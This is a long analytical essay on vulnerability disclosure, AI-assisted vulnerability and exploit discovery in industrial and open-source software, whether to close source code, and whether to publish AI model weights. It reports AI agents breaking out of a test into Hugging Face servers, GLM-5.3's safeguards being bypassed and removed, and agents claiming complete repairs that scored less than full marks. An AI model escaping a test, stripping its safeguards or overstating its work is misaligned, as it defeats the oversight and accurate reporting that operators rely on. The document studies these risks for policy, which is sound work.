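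Collections of unpublished vulnerabilities attract thieves. Intruders stole F5's list of unfixed faults, for example. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world using an exploit widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many computers still lacked it. Information about sites attracts intruders too. In January 2024 somebody broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied any.

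Security experts raised the same worry about the European rules while lawmakers were negotiating them. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of agencies would have access to a live database of unpatched faults. Even a report without technical details might be enough for an attacker, because a skilled person who knows a fault exists can often find it. They wanted manufacturers to report faults only after a remedy was public, and they wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline, and the Act's articles on reporting contain no such ban.

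The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets a national team delay passing a report to its counterparts if the manufacturer expects to have a remedy within 72 hours, or if the report alone would let unskilled attackers build an exploit. The team may also bypass a counterpart that cannot keep the information safe, or stop using the platform if it has been broken into. A delay protects the report but may leave another country's plants without a warning. The delay need not last long for equipment that is insecure by design, because advice to users can count as a remedy even without a patch.

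The European collection should also be less valuable to a thief than the Chinese one. In the SecureWorks data, attackers used about 12 of every 100 vulnerabilities. At that rate, a state that collects every vulnerability would hold 100 where one that collects only those under attack would hold at most 12, all already in use by attackers. Most of the other 88 may be unknown to any attacker until a thief, or the state itself, reads the reports.

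## Should code be closed now that AI can search it for vulnerabilities?

Most of these rules apply only after somebody has found a fault. AI models have made faults much cheaper to find, and in 2026 some organisations closed source code they had previously published for that reason. How much this protects them depends partly on how much more it costs to search a program without its source code, which Forescout measured in November 2026.

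### Ten networking stacks

The VxWorks faults were in a networking stack, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Manufacturers build these stacks into industrial equipment, medical devices and network hardware. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* reports that Forescout's researchers wanted to know what commercially available AI models could find in ten networking stacks on a small budget. The researchers had the source code for some targets and only compiled code for others.

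Conventional scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules that the team had written from records of earlier investigations. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the fault, and researchers could step in to guide it. The system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 as real vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unreported.

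The automated analysis took about 10 hours, and the checking took about 80. Inspecting the code cost $935 in model fees. Running the software brought the total to between $1,200 and $2,300, or $12 to $23 per confirmed vulnerability.

Forescout estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without the tool (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). The estimate comes from a manual investigation in 2020 and 2021 that had already covered seven of the ten stacks, so the team knew a good deal about where to look. The 90 hours also exclude the time spent building the system. An attacker starting from nothing would need longer, but only the first time.

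The system found only 33 of the 82 known vulnerabilities that the researchers used as a check, or about 40 per cent. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and worse on faults of logic or design. If the 99 unreported faults it found were also 40 per cent of the total, the ten stacks contained about 250, and roughly 150 are still undiscovered. The true total may well be higher, because the scanning rules came from faults that people already knew about.

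Compiled code took more work because the tools first had to reconstruct a readable version of the program, and errors in that step caused false alarms. Automated inspection cost about six times as much as it did for source code and took roughly twice as long. These figures exclude the human checking, which took up most of the 90 hours.

Anderson used *L* for the factor by which secrecy slows a searcher down, and cited an estimate of 3 to 5. Forescout's figures suggest a factor of about 2 in time and 6 in money. These are only loosely comparable, because *L* describes the time needed to find a vulnerability, while Forescout compared the time and money needed to inspect the code. If compiled code hides some faults altogether, the real factor is larger.

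False alarms can be a serious burden. Finite State (2026), a company that sells product security, announced results from a six-month study of device firmware. Its AI system produced 802 suspected faults of one general type that passed a first screening. The researchers could demonstrate 68 of them, or one in twelve. Forescout confirmed nearly one in three of its candidates, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Finite State counted only working demonstrations, and a suspected fault that nobody has demonstrated may still be real.

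Forescout uses its research to improve the security platform it sells, so it gains if plants worry about AI. The vulnerabilities are easier to trust than the time savings, because Siemens has identified affected building controllers among its products and several software projects have issued fixes.

### Carrying an exploit to another controller

Finding a fault is only part of an attacker's work. In September 2026 Forescout reported an experiment in which Claude helped write an exploit for a PLC without access to its source code. The researchers already had an exploit for one WAGO controller. A similar model had the same fault, but the exploit relied on details of the first model's firmware and had to be adapted. The researchers gave Claude the old exploit, the second model's firmware and a real PLC to test on.

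Forescout reports that Claude struggled a good deal. It first identified a different weakness, possibly a new one. In another session it misread the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work. It crashed the PLC, but taking control of it was much harder. The researchers switched to a model that could handle more material at once, pointed it to the faulty part of the firmware, and worked through some of the compiled code with it.

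The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74. Neither figure includes the earlier sessions or the researchers' time. After overcoming the main obstacle, Claude wrote two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to plan a program for controlling the PLC remotely, and one of its attempts permanently destroyed the device.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and without breaking the PLC. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* concluded that using AI this way was not yet worth the trouble for criminals. That seems right for anyone who wants control of a PLC. An attacker who only wants to stop the pumps may be satisfied with a crash, but usually has easier methods, as the attacks in Poland showed.

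Forescout did not repeat the experiment with source code, so nobody knows how much of the effort was due to the code being closed. Probably a fair amount was, because much of the researchers' help was explaining compiled code. Inspecting the networking stacks cost about $9 for each confirmed vulnerability, which would be about $57 at the sixfold rate. Even $57 is much less than the $536 spent on the last stage of a single exploit. If closed code protects a PLC, it may do so mainly by making exploits harder to write, which the sixfold figure does not measure.

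### Cal.com and the NHS

Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its open source code in April 2026, citing the risk of AI-assisted attacks. A company can also have a competitive reason to close its code, because doing so makes it harder for competitors to offer the same program. Swire distinguishes such competitive motives from security motives.

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has no competitors to shut out. On 29 April it sent staff guidance that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May. A repository is an online store for a program's code and its history. Teams could keep one public only for an "explicit and exceptional need" and with an engineering board's approval, which they had to request by 6 May, as Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) reported.

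The note gave two reasons. First, AI models could now take in and reason about code on a large scale. It named Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company says outperforms people at some hacking tasks. Second, public repositories could accidentally reveal configuration details and decisions about how systems fit together. The second reason is stronger than it may look, because earlier attackers have had to work hard to get this kind of site information. But a team can keep these details out of a repository without hiding the code.

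A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary, pending NHS England's assessment of the effect of AI. Saif Abed, who runs a health cybersecurity consultancy, thought it was a sensible temporary step but expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow. NHS England had already taken its open-source policy pages offline in December 2025, which it described as a routine clean-up.

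### The government's advice to stay open

On 14 May, three days after the NHS deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the UK's public digital services, told public bodies to keep publishing code by default. In *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, GDS accepts that source code helps attackers by reducing their uncertainty, and that AI may increase this advantage. It argues that weaknesses and slow repairs matter more than this advantage. GDS attributes this claim to "user research" but gives no figures, so it is a judgment by people who run such services.

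GDS sets a minimum standard for any public system. Each team needs:

- an owner accountable for the code and a plan for maintaining it
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and a process for handling the reports
- no passwords, keys or sensitive operational details in the repository
- a design that follows secure-by-design principles
- automatic checks for outdated components, vulnerabilities and leaked secrets
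- agreed deadlines for fixing serious vulnerabilities, and evidence of meeting them
- a clear label on code that nobody maintains, and an owner for any service still running it

A team that falls short of the standard should find the staff or retire the system. GDS does not accept closing the code as a substitute. Only a team that meets the standard may ask for an exception, by briefly explaining who the attacker is, what publishing the code would add and how harm could realistically follow. Exceptions should be narrow and expire unless somebody approves them again.

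This order of steps makes sense for a website that its owner can repair within days. It is less helpful to a team that has no money for staff and cannot switch off its service this year. Hiding the code would not fix that service, but it might delay an attacker, and GDS offers nothing else in the meantime.

The advice does not appear to have changed NHS England's course. In September, *Open by Default After AI* (2026), from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security, treated the advice as an answer to the closures. But on 23 November, more than six months after the deadline, Näder wrote in *Public code does not stay public by itself* (2026) that NHS England was still withdrawing public code, although its own service standard requires new code to be "open and reusable". Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open.

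### Copies, compiled code and live services

Terence Eden, who had advised the government on open source, argued in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that closing the code came too late. He had helped make sure that every NHS repository was backed up, and the licence allows anyone to republish the copies. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) describes a similar archive of code that various UK government bodies had removed.

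The argument that copies already exist is decisive on the day a repository closes, but it weakens as the team makes changes that the copies do not include. Anderson expected most faults to be in new code. If a team replaces a fifth of its code each year, the copies still match about 80 per cent of it after one year and about a third after five. Firmware in a pumping station may not change in ten years, so an old copy could help an attacker throughout that time.

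Eden also thought that most of the repositories were harmless, since they held data sets, guidance, research tools and web page designs. Hackaday found a similar mixture in the government archive. That is a good reason not to close everything, but it doesn't settle what to do with the few that matter. Eden added that the NHS had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, which ran on millions of phones, without any security incident.

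FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) also argues, as does Eden, that attackers can analyse compiled code and running systems without the source. Forescout's study supports this for software that customers receive. But much NHS code probably runs only on servers, where outsiders can't get even the compiled version and can only send requests and study the replies. The sixfold figure therefore does not apply to that code, and closing new server code may hinder attackers by considerably more.

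Closing server code moves some of the attacker's work from reading the code to probing the live service. Probing leaves records, as it does on a plant's network, and the owner can block the attempts, but closing the code only helps if somebody is watching for them.

### What the sixfold cost buys

For software that customers do receive, Forescout's figures give a rough estimate of the cost. If all $935 had been spent on source code, inspecting the same ten stacks in compiled form would have cost about $5,600. Both figures are too high, because some of the targets were already compiled. Checking the findings took 80 hours, or $8,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The table shows how the total depends on how long people need to check findings in compiled code.

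| Checking compiled code takes | Total with source code | Total with compiled code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same time | $8,900 | $13,600 | 1.5 |
| Twice as long | $8,900 | $21,600 | 2.4 |
| Six times as long | $8,900 | $53,600 | 6.0 |

A state that wanted to get into a particular system could easily afford any of these sums. It could also steal the source code, as the intruders at F5 did. Closing code that customers already hold in compiled form adds at most a few days to a state's work, unless the tools can find the faults only in source code.

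Criminals have to earn back what they spend on finding vulnerabilities, and they can choose their victims. The budget for inspecting ten open programs covers fewer than two closed ones, so a gang with no particular target would sensibly start with the open ones. Closing code therefore diverts some criminals to other people's software. This benefit shrinks as more owners close their code and disappears if everyone does. Many criminals will not search for new faults while default passwords and unpatched software are easy to find.

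The benefit of closing code also shrinks over time. If the cost of a given search halves every year, then in about two years and seven months searching closed code will cost what searching open code costs now. If it halves every six months, that will take a little over 15 months. These rates are only illustrations, but the models are improving quickly. ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* reports that 55 per cent of the AI models Forescout tested in 2025 failed at basic vulnerability research, and that every model it tested a year later succeeded.

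Some faults may be harder to find without source code than the sixfold figure implies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. The models had the source code but not the fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models may have done better partly from memory, because they could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

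Models look for logic bugs by inferring from the source code what the programmers intended. When the researchers told Mythos 5 which rule to check, it found 20 of the bugs through code review instead of 11. Compiled code usually lacks the names and comments that reveal a programmer's intentions, so closing the source may hide logic bugs fairly well. Anthropic's benchmark used source code, so it doesn't measure this effect.

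### Who looks at open code now

FSFE and GDS both warn that closing code means losing outside reviewers. GDS does not say how many faults outsiders have reported in public-sector code. The number may be small, since hardly anyone studies software like a hospital's internal tools in their spare time.

Companies with AI systems now give widely used open code a great deal of attention. Unit 42 searched 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, of which 99.4 per cent were previously unreported. Unit 42's parent company sells security products, but even a much lower count would support both sides of the argument, because openness allowed the search but years of openness had not exposed these faults.

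Somebody then has to fix the vulnerabilities AI finds. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told ITPro that vendors were already struggling with the number of reports, including false ones generated by AI. Some open-source projects have stopped paying for reports because of the false ones.

In one favorable case, researchers used AI models, including OpenAI's, to help find flaws in PHP, the open-source language behind most websites, and told its maintainers in August 2026. The maintainers had two months to prepare a fix before the public announcement in October, according to the Hindustan Times opinion piece *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. Even so, Amazon saw somebody trying to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement, and attackers were breaking into systems in several countries within days of it. Closing PHP's code in August would not have prevented this, because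 websites everywhere already ran it.

AI also gives owners an alternative to outside reviewers, which is the best argument for closing code. Anderson expected outside users' testing to outweigh a vendor's own before long. A vendor that closes its code can now buy much of that testing itself and pay less for it than attackers, who have to test without the source code, and this is the safest case in his model.

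Closing code works only if the owner searches it and repairs the faults found. Forescout's staff needed eight hours of checking for every hour of automated analysis, and their system still missed most of the known faults. An NHS team that closes its code without searching it loses the help of volunteers but still faces attackers. A team has a reasonable case for closing new server code for a few months while it searches and repairs it, and could publish the code afterwards. But GDS warns that private code tends to stay private, because teams find it harder to prepare for publication as time passes.

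If a PLC is already in service, publishing its source code would remove the modest delay that secrecy imposes on attackers, and plants could not quickly install the resulting fixes. The maker would do better to search its own code with AI and tell utilities which models need isolating before their next maintenance period.

Some equipment has no maker left to do this. One of Forescout's targets was firmware from a discontinued wireless access point whose manufacturer had gone out of business. The system found seven faults specific to that device, including administrator logins that nobody can change. Owners of such devices can only replace them or cut them off from the rest of the network, and they won't know to do either unless they hear about the faults.

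## Is releasing an AI model's weights like publishing a design?

Forescout used Claude models to search for faults. Anthropic controls access to these models, so it can refuse a request or close an account. Other companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run without permission. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and some can find and exploit vulnerabilities. People debating whether to publish weights often reuse old arguments about source code, which apply only partly.

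### What a release leaves out

A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, which a computer uses to calculate a response to each request. Companies that publish the weights usually also supply software to run the model, but seldom the training data or training code.

Weights therefore resemble firmware more than source code. Someone who has them can run the model and change its behaviour by training it further, but cannot tell from them what the model learned or rebuild it from scratch. A utility that uses an open-weight model has to trust whoever trained it. A commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw exploitable later, but argues against banning the models for that reason. Users of closed models must also trust the developer, and they can examine even less.

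### A specification and a tool

| | Published protocol or source code | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| What it helps people attack | Products that use the design | Any software the user points the model at |
| What an attacker still has to do | Understand it, find a fault and write an exploit | Set the task, pay for computing and correct the model's mistakes |
| What the publisher can do about misuse | Fix the product | Little, since old copies work as before |
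| Built-in restrictions | None | Trained refusals, which users can remove |
| What defenders gain | Outside scrutiny of that design | A private tool for searching their own systems |

If the PLC maker publishes its protocol, the document helps attackers who can write a program, and only against equipment that uses the protocol. If an AI company publishes a model that can find vulnerabilities, the model helps people attack the PLC, the engineering workstation and the billing system, even if some of them cannot program. Shevlane and Dafoe thought publication gave the most help to people who could use knowledge but not discover it, and a capable model adds many people to that group.

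Releasing a model's weights is more like releasing Metasploit than publishing a specification, because both give less skilled people a working tool. But each Metasploit module exploits a particular fault and stops working against a plant that has patched it, while attackers can use a model to look for another fault.

Nobody can recall published model weights or a published protocol. A protocol's maker can at least correct the weaknesses it reveals, though plants may take years to install the correction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards, choose who has access or withdraw the model.

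Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to limit misuse of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen). Anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training goes with the weights. Trained refusals are often easy to bypass, though. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic researchers also altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still did most of its normal work. Anthropic competes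 with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models.

The same freedom is useful to defenders. The benefits AISI lists are private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, protection against a provider changing or withdrawing the model, and safety research that requires the weights. Private hosting is especially useful to a plant, because its engineers could have a model check the control logic and the network diagram without sending either to an outside company. A small utility probably doesn't own the hardware to run the largest models, but a contractor might.

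### Who should have the tool

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have access to advanced cyber defence tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control those tools.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics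 in a week and a hospital can't, which is also true of a pumping station.

Seger and colleagues (2023) made an earlier case for caution about future models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits to most software and AI development, but argued that some models likely to appear soon could carry risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits. They argued that developers should not publish such models, at least at first, and could give researchers access in other ways.

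Z.ai's complaint resembles the criticism of OpenAI over GPT-2, since in both cases a few insiders can use the model and everyone else has to trust them. The charge that AI companies are reviving security through obscurity is only half right, because a manufacturer that relies on obscurity hides a weakness in its own product, while an AI company that doesn't release its weights withholds a tool that works on other people's products. Unlike a protocol specification, a model that writes exploits cannot meet Kerckhoffs's standard of doing no harm in enemy hands.

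Withholding a model's weights does not fix the weaknesses in a programmable logic controller, so any protection it gives lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model. Commercial motives also complicate the argument on both sides, because a company that sells access to its model has a reason to keep the weights secret, while one trying to win users from an established rival has a reason to release them.

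### Marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) assessed the risk of open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what attackers could already do by other means. They thought open models encouraged innovation and competition and gave more people a say in decisions about AI. They found too little research on misuse such as cyberattacks to tell how much open models added to the risk that existing technology already posed.

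Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Applied to an unskilled person who wants to stop the town's pumps with the help of an open-weight model, they look roughly like this:

1. Specify the threat. The attacker can reach the PLC over a network but cannot write an exploit.
2. Assess the risk without open models. It is already high if the PLC has a default password or speaks plain Modbus.
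3. Assess the existing defences. The utility can take the PLC off the internet, but may need a year to patch it.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. Tests on browsers and simulated office networks suggest that it could, but they say little about PLCs.
5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against. Disconnecting the PLC works whoever wrote the exploit.
6. State the uncertainties. Nobody knows how many people would attack a plant if they had the skill.

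For a PLC with a factory password, an open model adds almost no risk because the attacker doesn't need it. The added risk rises as the utility fixes the easily exploited weaknesses, because the remaining ones take skill to exploit. A finding that open models add little risk to badly protected plants is therefore weak evidence about well protected ones.

The answer also depends on what the new model is compared with. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* mentions closed models and earlier technologies. Companies can also compare a new release with the open models already available, which makes the risk added by each release look small. If five companies in turn publish a model that raises successful attacks by 4 per cent over the one before, the total increase is about 22 per cent. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to "somebody else will publish it" applies here too.

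The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, considered three options in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The government could restrict weights, accept or promote openness, or keep evaluating the models and build the capacity to respond. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting the weights of models then available. NTIA valued openness for giving small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals access to AI tools. It also admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

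The recommendation was therefore a judgment about the evidence in 2024, and NTIA left room to change it. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wanted the government to measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones and to act on the results, restricting access if necessary.

OpenAI estimated the marginal risk of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before publishing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), assumed that somebody would retrain the model for harm, so they trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level, and it did not go far beyond other open-weight models.

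Testing the retrained model is the right approach, because a determined attacker would use that version. But the conclusion holds only for the retraining methods OpenAI tried, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if somebody finds a better method. A company whose model is well ahead of every other open model could not use the same defence.

### How far behind open models are

In July 2026, AISI made the measurement that NTIA had asked for. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. It also ran them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out.

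Its main estimate is that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the best, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind on that test.

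Several later measurements concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026 after holding the weights back for two weeks of safety work. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put the model about four months behind the leading American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag, using an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

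| Who measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The cipher in the MIFARE Classic card stayed secret for 14 years. Keeping a model's weights secret seems to protect it for less than a year, because competitors can train similar models without uncovering the weights.

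The number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones doesn't directly measure the danger they pose. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an attack on the practice network "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts in July 2026, about three months after Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) by UK AISI and CAISI (the NIST centre that tests AI models). If attempts are independent, an attacker would need 22 of them with K3 for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with two or three with the best closed models. On a practice network, the extra attempts only cost money. On a live network, each failure also risks setting off an alarm, a risk that "The Last Ones" leaves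 out because it has no defenders.

Open models are often cheap enough to make up for some failures. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so the cost of running a private copy may differ.

Commercial tests have found smaller gaps between open-weight and closed models. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that when the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks, DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model completed 81 per cent. In the harder network, DeepSeek completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New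 Test* reports that two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding planted faults in web applications. That test included no Anthropic models, and it ran every model inside a purpose-built attack system, which may have compensated for some models' weaknesses.

AI models have quickly become better at writing exploits. On a benchmark of 41 faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test closer to the problems industrial plants face. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from Firefox patches that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each.

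Firefox users wait days or weeks for an update, while a plant may wait years, so a model that can turn a patch into an exploit is most useful against equipment that owners rarely update. But Firefox's source code is public, whereas a PLC maker normally distributes its patches as compiled firmware. Forescout's difficulties with the WAGO controller suggest that turning those patches into exploits would be harder.

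Closed models have since advanced. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected simulated network every time they completed a run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had automated protection but no people defending it, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

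OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. However, AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps.

In these comparisons, AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer cannot do. For a criminal whom the closed companies refuse or ban, the best model available may already be an open-weight one, however far open models lag behind closed ones.

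### What attackers have done with them

There is little public evidence of attackers using open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described a malicious program that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for the infected computer. The program reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so its developers were relying on a copy that someone else controlled and could have cut off.

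Soon after GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security. He also said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real use weren't very good. Forum discussions are weak evidence of attacks, and the poor exploits may have been made with less capable models that attackers have since replaced.

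Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects the larger effect to come from criminals who privately run open-weight models as teams of semi-autonomous agents. He thinks no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so help with many ordinary tasks could change it more than a model that excels at finding faults. This forecast is hard to check because providers cannot see how private copies are used. Investigators who find an exploit may be unable to tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

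### Attack and repair on secret vulnerabilities

Whether a published model favours attackers depends partly on whether it repairs software as well as it breaks it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested this in October on five pieces of software whose flaws had no public advisory or fix, so that models could not look up an answer. Four had real flaws, and the fifth was a protocol variant the researchers built. Each model had three hours to try to write an exploit and another three to try to write a repair.

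Heldt and colleagues do not label the models as open or closed, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are open-weight. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Model | Open-weight? | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.600 | 0.217 |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 0.593 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Not stated | 0.533 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 0.519 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.133 | 0.233 |
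| OpenAI model through its Daybreak Blue security programme | No | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 0.044 | 0.217 |

GLM-5.3 attacked almost as well as Opus 5 and had the best repair score. The OpenAI and Google models' low attack scores could partly reflect refusals, although the model that OpenAI offers to approved security users did no better. Each average covers only nine or ten comparisons on software that the researchers chose because they knew it well, so the ranking could easily change with other targets.

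Repair scored higher than attack on two of the five pieces of software and lower on the other three. On two of those three, no repair earned any credit. A repair must stop the attack and keep the program working, while an exploit only has to succeed, so a lower repair score does not mean attackers have an advantage of that size. It does reflect a real difficulty for defenders, because a secured pump controller must still run the pumps.

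Three closed models also had mixed results on 209 publicly known memory faults. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, but chance could explain that difference.

Some repairs stopped only the attack that the model had seen. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 intervals in which the original exploit no longer worked and nobody changed the software between tests. In 92 of them (about one in six), another exploit succeeded. This is not a failure rate for finished patches, because some intervals share an origin and some include unfinished work.

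In a separate experiment, an attacking agent that could read each repair before responding won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so the result does not mean that the attacker bypassed 115 sound repairs.

The agents were also unreliable judges of their own work. In 9 of the 12 sampled and scored cases where an agent claimed to have completely repaired a nonpublic flaw, the repair earned less than full marks. A website's owner can correct a faulty patch the next day, but a utility that installs one on a PLC during its annual shutdown may have to keep it until the next shutdown. In the meantime, anyone with a copy of the model can study the patch.

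## Do defenders gain from getting a capable model first?

Publishing a model's weights gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to put defenders ahead with a restricted release, giving a capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to users it had selected. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving defenders "a head start". Participants could use the model to search their own programs and open-source code for vulnerabilities. The programme thus gave vendors early use of a tool for finding many faults, whereas coordinated disclosure gives them early notice of one.

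### What the model could do

Independent tests supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it solved 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. It also completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

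AISI's other practice network, Cooling Tower, is closer to a pumping station. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure to complete the attack is weak evidence about its skill with controllers. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. In both tests, the attacker starts inside an undefended network.

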